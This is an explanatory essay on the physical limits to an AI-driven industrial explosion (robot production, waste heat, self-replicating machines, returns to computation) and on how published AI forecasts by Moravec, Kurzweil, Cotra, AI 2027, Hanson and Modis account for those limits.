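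Robot production is starting from a very low level. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which already do useful work, was 570,000 a year and doubling only every eight years. As Epoch AI notes elsewhere, today's industrial robots only repeat tasks that someone has programmed, so they could not run the self-sustaining economy that Binder models.

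The first component to run out would be the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, and the world makes three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Building a new factory also takes time, six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Producing ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

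Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. By the end of 2030, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. To reach 10 million from the 200,000 they expect in 2027, production would have to double about every six months, faster than Binder's economy grows. The two findings are compatible because a small industry can grow by drawing steel, motors and workers from a large one, while an entire economy has no such outside source. Even at 10 million robots a year, replacing a billion manual workers one for one would take a century.

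Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a far higher figure of nearly a billion robots that could be made each year, perhaps within five years. It assumes that the factories that now make about 90 million cars a year switch to robots weighing 80 kilograms and keep half their output by weight. But weight is a poor measure of how hard a robot is to build, since a billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world now makes.

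Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. Their figures therefore describe the start of an industrial explosion but reveal little about its later speed. An essay or model based on input-output tables has the opposite weakness because it assumes that the robots already work. According to a post sharing Forethought's interview with Binder, his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 economic indicators, found no decisive evidence in June 2026 that explosive growth had begun.

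Raw materials could also limit growth. Gold and silver are both important for electronics, and a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's output of them from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that scarce materials don't impose a hard limit. Manufacturers can often replace a rare material with a common one, and the human body shows that carbon, oxygen and nitrogen are enough to make a capable worker. But nobody knows how to build a robot from those elements, so a shortage of particular metals could still slow growth for years.

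### The heat limit

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth can shed this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it gets warmer. In balance:

absorbed sunlight + waste heat = surface area × σT⁴

Here T is the absolute temperature at which the planet radiates, and σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴). The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight, which gives a T of 255 K. The surface is about 33 K warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat.

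Waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W, which is sixty times humanity's present energy use and 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022) puts the present energy imbalance from climate change at about 1 watt per square metre. Because radiated heat grows with the fourth power of temperature, 1% more heat would raise the Earth's temperature by a quarter of 1%, or about 0.6 K. Feedbacks would add to this warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

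The table shows the warming from added heat, not counting feedbacks. It compares growth of 2.3% a year, the rate Murphy takes from the past century, with the yearly doubling that Binder considers possible.

| Energy use, compared with today | Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Time at 2.3% a year | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1% | 0.6 K | 180 years | 6 years |
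| 600 times | 10% | 6 K | 280 years | 9 years |
| 3,000 times | 50% | 27 K | 350 years | 12 years |

Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He intends this to show that such growth can't continue, not as a prediction. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that even at about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet could become uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years.

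Waste heat would become dangerous well before the boiling point. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which 10% to 21% more sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse effect, where evaporating water traps so much heat that the planet can't cool down. If waste heat has the same effect as sunlight, the Earth would reach that point at roughly 600 to 1,300 times present energy use. Forethought's 3,000-fold increase would therefore be fatal if the energy came from nuclear reactors or was beamed down from solar satellites.

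Solar panels on the ground are different, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. A panel turns some of that light into electricity, which becomes heat in the chip that uses it. The planet gains heat only if the panel absorbs more light than the surface it covers. Suppose bare ground absorbs 70% of the incoming light, while a panel absorbs 90% and converts 20% of the incoming light into electricity. The panel then adds as much heat to the planet as it produces in electricity. Over dark ocean, which already absorbs nearly all the light, it would add almost none. More efficient panels would also add less heat per unit of electricity.

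Ground-based solar power has its own limit, however. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the efficiency of current cells at about 20% and the limit for any solar device at about 70%. Cells at 20% would supply 24,000 TW if they intercepted all 120,000 TW of sunlight, or 1,200 times what humanity uses. To supply 3,000 times current use, cells at the 70% limit would have to intercept about 70% of the light, leaving little for plants. If people stopped at sixty times current use instead, Forethought's total of 23 orders of magnitude would fall only to about 21. The heat limit restricts the size of an economy on Earth much more than it restricts the effective compute in Forethought's estimate, which comes mostly from software and better chips.

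Abbot and Malani point out that moving the machines into space would remove the problem, because their heat would no longer reach the ground. But to use the sun's whole output and radiate it away at 300 K, the machines would have to form a shell about 1.7 times as far from the sun as the Earth is. At one kilogram per square metre, the shell would weigh more than Mars. Hotter machines could form a smaller shell, but their Landauer limit would be higher. Forethought's last nine orders of magnitude therefore break no physical law, but probably require dismantling a planet.

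### Can an economy grow without more energy?

Murphy accepts that an economy can keep growing for a time after its energy use levels off, but not forever. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy when energy use stops rising, and the rest keeps the total growing by 2.3% a year. After a century, physical goods would make up 5% of the economy, and after two centuries 0.5%. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, even though people couldn't do without them and producers couldn't make more of them. Murphy considers this absurd, because one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price.

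Abbot and Malani argue that the limit may be very far off. Income per unit of energy has risen by 1.2% a year since 1965. If that continues and the population stays constant, income per person can grow by 1.2% a year without using more energy. If income instead grew at its historical rate of 1.73%, energy use would rise by 0.53% a year. Their formula then puts a runaway greenhouse about 1,300 to 1,450 years away, although they round this up to 1,500 to 2,000.

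Efficiency gains of 1.2% a year would do little to help a robot economy that doubled every year. Over ten years, they would cut the energy used per unit of output by about 11%, while output would grow more than a thousandfold. Only much faster efficiency gains, or growth in activities that use hardly any energy, could postpone the heat limit for long. Chips have become about 40% more efficient each year, but mining and steelmaking have not improved as fast.

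### Machines that copy themselves

Davidson and Hadshar's last stage is molecular manufacturing, in which machines about the size of molecules build larger things piece by piece. Like bacteria, these machines could copy themselves faster than factories can. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in good conditions. At that rate, with unlimited food, the descendants of a single cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would outweigh the Earth in 44 hours. In practice, bacteria run out of food almost at once, and supplies would limit the machines too.

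Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar suggest from these examples that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses a case for weekly doubling. Davidson and Hadshar treat the biological figures as an upper bound on speed. A reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah's speed is not the limit for vehicles. But robots might double more slowly than laboratory bacteria, which are supplied with food, because a robot economy would have to mine and refine its own materials.

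Physics sets a minimum for the heat that copying releases. In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England showed that each copy must increase the total entropy of the machine and its surroundings by at least:

k ln(g ÷ δ)

In this formula, g is the rate at which the machine makes copies, δ is the rate at which a copy would spontaneously turn back into raw materials, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A durable machine has a very small δ, so it must release more heat than a fragile one that copies itself equally fast. A bacterium is so complicated that it is extremely unlikely to turn back into raw materials spontaneously, so its minimum is large. By England's rough estimate, *E. coli* releases less than ten times this minimum, so evolution has left fairly little room to reduce that heat.

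England's bound rises only with the logarithm of copying speed, so copying a thousand times faster raises the minimum by 6.9 times Boltzmann's constant per copy, the same as erasing ten bits. The heat released per second is a more serious problem. Suppose that making a kilogram of machinery releases 10 million joules, roughly a third of the energy in a kilogram of coal. Machines that doubled once a day would give off about 80 W per kilogram, and 15 billion tonnes of them would release heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If they doubled every 20 minutes, 200 million tonnes would release that much. Very fast replication on Earth could therefore continue only briefly or with a limited mass of machines.

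### Does more computation keep buying more intelligence?

Even unlimited computation would be of little use if it stopped making AI more capable. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would grow exponentially. He argued in part that speed isn't intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. This argument counts against forecasts that rely on faster chips alone. But developers also use computation to train larger models on more data, and Walsh attributed most of the progress in deep learning up to 2016 to larger networks and data sets.

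Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to learn. His evidence, which is now old, is that better speech recognition had not led to better learning algorithms, and that people had worked hard for every improvement. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. This weakens Walsh's argument but doesn't refute it, because writing the code for an experiment is still easier than knowing which experiment to run.

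Walsh also argues that self-improvement may bring diminishing returns. If an AI system's first redesign adds half of its original intelligence, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the system can improve forever without more than doubling its intelligence. He adds that the problems may get harder, and quotes Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that a "complexity brake" would slow the scientific understanding of the mind.

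80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* replies that whether returns diminish too quickly is an empirical question. Suppose the number of chips stays the same and each doubling of research effort doubles the quality of AI algorithms r times. Better algorithms allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, whose work improves the algorithms again. If r is 0.5, the first doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and progress tapers off at a total of two doublings. If r is 1.2, each round is larger than the last until something else runs short. Estimates from past research suggest that r may be below one but has a good chance of being above it. These estimates are based on the work of human researchers who had growing numbers of chips for their experiments, so they may be too optimistic about progress from software alone.

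How quickly returns diminish also depends on how one measures intelligence. Walsh points out that exponential growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's guess for GPT-6 implies 5,000 times as much training computation as GPT-4, and assumes a gap between them like the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If each such advance takes another 5,000-fold increase, the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth are enough for about six advances. Returns per operation would fall steeply, but six advances of that size could still change a great deal.

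Some problems would stay out of reach even with far more computation. To find the best combination of n yes-or-no choices by trying them all, a computer has to check 2ⁿ combinations. 23 orders of magnitude more computation would let it handle only 76 more choices, and 32 orders of magnitude only 106 more. Walsh concedes that programs often find good answers to such problems without checking every combination, though for some problems even a good approximation is too hard to find. He also suggests that intelligence might have an undiscovered upper limit. He sees no reason to think that people are close to such a limit, or that it must be far above them.

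An industrial explosion could happen even if intelligence stopped rising. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise economic growth even if machines never improved themselves, while automating research alone might not do so. Robots no smarter than people could build factories and more robots, and their numbers could grow until limited by energy, materials or heat.

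## Do published forecasts take these limits into account?

Most published forecasts include the supply of computation in some form. Fewer include electricity, and hardly any include heat. Whether an omission matters depends on the forecast's method, because forecasts based on chip prices and those based on expert opinion go wrong in different ways.

### Extrapolating hardware

The oldest method estimates the brain's computing power and predicts when a cheap computer will match it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up his estimate for the retina to get 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain. He checked this against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth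 of his estimate for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody has measured that fraction.

Moravec expected $1,000 computers of this power in the 2020s, but he expected the intelligence itself to come later. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with such computers would start to rival people by 2050. Neither work gives a date for uploading.

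He considered heat and miniaturisation, but treated both as problems that the industry would solve. He recalled that engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips would soon produce too much heat to remove, and that progress then sped up. He expected components based on quantum interference to take over as ordinary transistors reached their limits. Those components haven't taken over, but performance has kept rising. The paper doesn't estimate how much electricity large numbers of humanlike machines would use.

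An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so $1,000 buys about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second. That is a third of Moravec's target, with a few years left to reach it and newer chips on sale. Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec observed that computers had always had about one megabyte for each MIPS, and by that rule an H100 should hold 1,000 terabytes, but it holds 0.08 terabytes.

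His economic assumption was even less accurate. He thought that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person while millions of real people were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Yet he points out in the same paper that a factory could train software on a large computer and copy it into any number of small robots. Copying makes expensive training worthwhile, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars on training.

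Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing speed also rose over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls an early figure of 10¹² operations per second, which people at the time thought far too pessimistic. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he used 10¹³ and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it in the early 2000s, but no human-level machine followed. The hardware forecast was right, but it was little help in predicting when the software would exist.

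### Kurzweil's two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) set higher requirements for uploading a person than for matching human abilities, because an upload has to capture details of each neuron and connection.

| | Human-level machine | Uploaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| Memory (bits) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ |
| When $1,000 buys the computation | Early 2020s | Early 2030s |
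| Expected date | 2029 | End of the 2030s |

Kurzweil's 2029 date is for a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He put uploading later partly because he thought a working human-level simulation would first have to show which details of the brain matter.

The forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by the early 2020s has failed. At H100 prices, $1,000 buys only about 1/300 of that. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a list of points from Kurzweil's 2024 book, gives a doubling time of 16 months for computation per dollar. At that rate, the gap would take 11 years to close, and the milestone would be reached in about 2033.

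A human-level machine does not have to run for as little as $1,000. Ten H100 chips perform 10¹⁶ operations per second and ten thousand perform 10¹⁹, at least with 16-bit numbers. Uploading still lacks a way to scan the brain. Kurzweil expected the technology for "nanobots", robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, by the late 2020s. Nobody has built anything close to them, so scanning a brain for uploading still has to wait until death. According to the Live Forever Club list, Kurzweil's newer book predicts that nanobots will copy a living person's memories and personality in the early 2040s. He told Science Friday that he was keeping his dates of 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the "singularity", his name for a profound and disruptive expansion of human intelligence by machines.

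Unlike Moravec, Kurzweil worked out an energy budget. He expected world energy use to double to about 30 TW by 2030, which solar panels could supply by capturing 0.03% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Reversible computing would cut the energy needed for computation by up to a billionfold, and smaller components would cut it by another thousandfold. He also cited an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that people could use about 10¹⁵ W without upsetting the planet's energy balance. That is close to the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W at which waste heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight.

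His date of 2045 depends on those savings. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, and that $1,000 will buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, or 10³⁵ calculations per second. At Forethought's ceiling for irreversible computers, 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, these machines would draw 3,300 TW, about 170 times humanity's present energy use. A single $1,000 computer would draw 3.3 MW. The forecast therefore requires reversible computing on an enormous scale within two decades, but the test chip of August 2025 saved about 30%.

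AI Impacts finds other gaps in the argument. There is no explanation of why the singularity should come when new machines exceed human brains a billionfold rather than in the early 2030s, when they match them. The argument compares the computers built in one year with all the brains alive, and it includes no measure of whether software will keep pace with hardware. The book's figures are also inconsistent. In the passage on uploading, $1,000 buys 10¹⁹ calculations per second in the early 2030s, but the calculation for 2045 uses 10¹⁷ for the same period.

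### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI describes the framework as treating computation as a key bottleneck. Cotra made several estimates based on biology, weighted them, and calculated when a developer could afford the computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post on the report, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

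Her lowest anchor starts from the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and adds an allowance for machines that learn less efficiently. Three anchors assume a neural network that computes about as much per second as a brain, and differ in the length of the tasks it has to learn, from seconds to years. Longer tasks take more computation to learn because the network has to act for longer before it gets feedback. Another anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

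The highest anchor is the computation that nervous systems have performed in the whole of evolution. They have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was a tiny animal that computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Large brains hardly affect the total. Eight billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' total, and there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 project by Ahuja and Schmidt, uses a thermodynamic argument to propose 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP instead. Critics also doubt that the figure is a true upper limit, because it counts only what happened inside the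 animals, and engineers who reran evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well.

Cotra's model includes the price of computation, spending and better algorithms, but has no separate limit on electricity. Adding one shows which anchors are physically possible. The table compares the energy for one training run with humanity's total energy use, at 20 TW. "Today's chips" perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and "best conventional chips" perform 2.9 × 10¹⁴, the limit Ho and colleagues estimated.

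| Anchor | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | FLOP with the best algorithms Cotra expected by 2100 | Energy: 2020 algorithms, today's chips | Energy: best algorithms, best conventional chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medium-length tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ | 5 years | 1.4 hours |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ | 16,000 years | 20 days |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ | 16 million years | 5.5 years |

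Energy therefore makes the evolution anchor impractical on conventional chips throughout the century, but it leaves the medium anchor well within reach if algorithms improve as Cotra expected. The evolution anchor had little influence on her median date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that keeping only a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days barely changes the result. (It puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's own figure.)

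### Why Cotra's date moved

Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040 in 2022, but by 2026 even that seemed too late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 review by John Crox to explain the error. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's data showed 10.7-fold growth. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at 30% a year when the measured figure was 200%.

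That 30% came mainly from a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered that rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broad, transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found instead that measured progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have easy improvements to find.

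A later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch's figures into it. A rough calculation with the medium anchor also gives 2030. Grok 4's training in 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Growing 10.7-fold a year, that figure reaches 3 × 10³⁴ in late 2030.

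At the assumed pace of algorithmic progress, physical limits would hardly delay this. The training run would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, twice the size Epoch considered feasible by 2030, and better algorithms would halve that requirement in under a year. But the calculation assumes that algorithms improve nearly 100,000-fold between 2020 and 2030, and Cotra thought they could improve only about a thousandfold by 2100 for this anchor. If she was right, the run would need 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 150 times Epoch's figure, and electricity and chips would matter a great deal. How much physical limits constrain this forecast therefore depends mostly on how far software can improve, which the laws of physics don't determine.

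### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is no guide to the amount a machine needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 W, but nobody would conclude from this that human-level AI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 W. He also expected someone to discover a better approach to building AI before the 2050s, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

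According to Astral Codex Ten, no such discovery had overturned the trend by 2026, and existing methods improved with more computation much as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come sooner than her median if deep learning paid off quickly or a new approach appeared, and deep learning does seem to be paying off quickly. His conclusion that AI would come sooner has therefore held up better than his reason for distrusting her anchors.

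Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms and defends a more modest use of the method. Its argument is that if a wasteful way of building AI would become affordable by a certain date, a better way should work by then or earlier. This is reasonable where engineers know a method that would work at the required scale, but weaker for the evolution anchor, since nobody knows how to set up an artificial evolution that would produce intelligence.

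The same objection applies to sceptics. Krauss, and later Stiefel and Coggan, also treated a quantity from biology as a requirement for machines. If such an anchor is too unreliable to show that AI will come by 2052, it is also too unreliable to rule that out.

Another critic, who writes as Nostalgebraist, argued that Cotra's model depends almost entirely on the assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. Astral Codex Ten replies that developers seem likely to reach the required computation before that trend ends. This reply holds for the lower anchors but not for the evolution anchor, because the price of electricity limits how cheap computation can get. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough energy for about 10²² FLOP on the best conventional chips, so the electricity for 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost 10¹⁹ dollars, roughly 100,000 times the world's annual economic output.

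### Scenarios and surveys

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent around the end of 2027. Its compute supplement projects that the world will have about 100 million H100-equivalents by then, ten times as many as in early 2025. If the world's supply keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach 100 million in early 2028, so the scenario's hardware projection is close to the trend.

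The date depends more on how soon AI can do long tasks without help. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's guess that AI would seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. Measurements by the research organisation METR suggest that the systems of early 2026 could handle tasks that take people somewhere between hours and a day. Going from an eight-hour day to a working month takes between four and five doublings. That would take about a year and a half if task length doubles every four months, or about two and a half years if it doubles every seven.

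In its 2026 updates, the group assumes that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible. A safety pause or a fall in investment could therefore make the dates wrong, even if no physical limit slowed progress.

Surveys leave such assumptions to the respondents. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace's team told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, but gave them no figures for future chips, electricity or investment. Energy costs affect whether machines are cheaper than workers, but readers can't tell from the dates respondents gave whether they considered those costs.

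"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines will outperform humans at every task. A survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. The newer survey also asked about automating all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same achievement, but the 50% date was 2116. The wording of the question evidently affects the answers more than any plausible estimate of electricity supply would.

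### Hanson's cities and Modis's curves

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is an optimistic scenario that accounts for energy and cooling. Hanson assumed that people would learn to emulate brains within roughly a century, before anyone built human-level AI from scratch, and worked out what an economy of emulations ("ems") would look like. Ems would benefit from being close together, so he placed them in a few very dense cities. Cold water would flow in through branching pipes and carry the heat away. With this design, the share of space used for cooling would need to grow only slowly as a city expanded.

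He also expected ems to run on reversible hardware, which uses less energy per operation when it runs more slowly. Suppose an operation takes a time t, renting the hardware costs h per second, and the energy and cooling cost e ÷ t. Then:

cost per operation = ht + e ÷ t

An em's cost is lowest when its owner spends as much on hardware as on energy and cooling.

Ems would need hardware like this. A simple brain model on H100 chips would draw 146 MW, and at that rate a billion emulations would draw more power than the Earth absorbs from the sun. If better conventional chips cut the power 207-fold, the emulations would still draw 35 times as much as humanity uses now. Hanson imagined the economy doubling every month or so. If energy use grew that fast from today's level, waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight within six months.

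Hanson's book puts emulation before human-level AI built from scratch, and that order now looks wrong. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in twenty years, and they typically answered 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years, which left plenty of time for emulation to come first. Forecasters now mostly debate dates within the next two decades, and nearly all expect AI built from scratch to arrive before emulation.

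Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, argued by contrast in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-shaped logistic curve, which later flattens. In 2002 he had fitted such a curve to lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and civilisation. He concluded that the pace of change had already reached its maximum and would decline.

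Any physical growth must slow eventually, but it is hard to tell when from the growth itself. A logistic curve with ceiling M, midpoint t₀ and early growth rate k has the form:

X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Well before the midpoint, the logistic curve is almost the same as the exponential curve M × e^(k(t − t₀)). The two differ by 1% when X has reached 1% of the ceiling, and by 10% when it has reached 10%. The early curve therefore barely changes if the ceiling doubles and the midpoint moves later by ln 2 ÷ k. For a quantity that grows fourfold a year, doubling the ceiling moves the midpoint by half a year, and multiplying it by a thousand moves the midpoint by only about five years. Estimates of the computation in a training run can easily be wrong by more than 10%, so the ceiling can't be determined from past runs.

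A logistic curve is more useful when its ceiling is estimated independently of the trend data. Ho and colleagues, for example, put the limit for conventional chips at 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency starts by doubling every 2.7 years and follows a logistic curve towards that limit, it falls 10% behind the exponential trend only after about 12 years and reaches half the ceiling after 21. A forecaster who waited for the data to show a slowdown would therefore have little warning of the limit.

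Modis's own data have a further weakness, because they depend on judgments about which events count as turning points and how important each one is. Since he published, the computation used to train AI has grown faster than computing did in the decades before. This growth counts against his view that the peak had passed, though it doesn't refute his general claim.

### Comparing the methods

| Forecast | Method | Limits modelled | Outcome so far |
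|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998: brain-equivalent $1,000 computers in the 2020s | Retina estimate and price trend | Miniaturisation and heat, treated as solvable | Speed close to target, fast memory far behind |
| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level machine by 2029 | Brain estimate and price trend | Energy supply, heat, reversible computing | Price milestone missed, final date not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005: uploading by the end of the 2030s | The same, with a trend in scanning | The same | No nanobots, and date moved to the early 2040s |
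| Cotra, 2020: 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 | Biological anchors | Price of computation, spending, algorithms | Spending and price close, algorithms far too slow |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: superintelligence around the end of 2027 | Scenario based on trends | Chip production and electricity | Hardware near the trend, final date not yet due |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: 50% chance of machines better and cheaper at every task by 2047 | Survey | None specified | Not yet due, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey |
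| Hanson, 2016: an economy of emulations within about a century | Scenario based on economics and engineering | Energy, cooling, signal delay | Not yet due, but AI is well ahead of emulation |
| Modis, 2002 and 2012: pace of change past its peak | Logistic curves | A ceiling inferred from past growth | Growth in AI computation has sped up |

Of these tools, only a bound from first principles can show that something is impossible at any date. The machines Kurzweil forecasts for 2045 cannot be ordinary irreversible computers running on today's energy supply, whatever happens to prices. Bounds mislead when people apply them to machines they don't cover or compare them with a requirement that is only a guess.

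Forecasters use biological anchors to estimate by analogy how much computation is required. Cotra's anchors ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP before she adjusted them, and even if compute grew 10.7-fold a year, crossing that range would take more than 16 years. Anchors can help a forecaster decide whether to think in decades or millennia, but the date depends on which anchor the forecaster believes and on how well machines can manage without what biology needed.

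Forecasters can get a date by extending a trend, but the date can be far off if they pick the wrong trend. Of the two trends in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, one gave a date about 13 years too early and the other a date about two years too late. A forecast can also fail even though its trend continues. Supercomputers passed the speed given in *Mind Children*, but no thinking machine appeared.

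Bottleneck studies, such as Epoch's, are most reliable over a few years, because power stations and factories take that long to build and people can count the ones under construction. They estimate how large a training run the supply allows, but not what the resulting model will be able to do. They go wrong when they leave out an input or a substitute for one. Two of the assumptions about power in Epoch's 2024 study were wrong, and its result held up only because the errors nearly cancelled.

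A survey can draw on unpublished knowledge about what works in the laboratory, which none of the other methods can. But it only shows what researchers believe, and researchers who know how to train a model may not be good judges of how fast the grid can expand.

Optimists have made their worst errors in dating tools that have to work inside living tissue, and sceptics in judging how much computation or time a task would need. Kurzweil expected brain scanning to improve as steadily as chips, and it didn't. Engineers in the 1970s thought chips were close to their limits, Krauss estimated that computers would take 120 years to match the brain's efficiency, and the researchers Hanson asked implied that human-level AI was centuries away. Optimists still make this kind of mistake when they apply chip trends to laboratory work, as do sceptics when they assume that a task requires as much computation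 or time as today's methods use.
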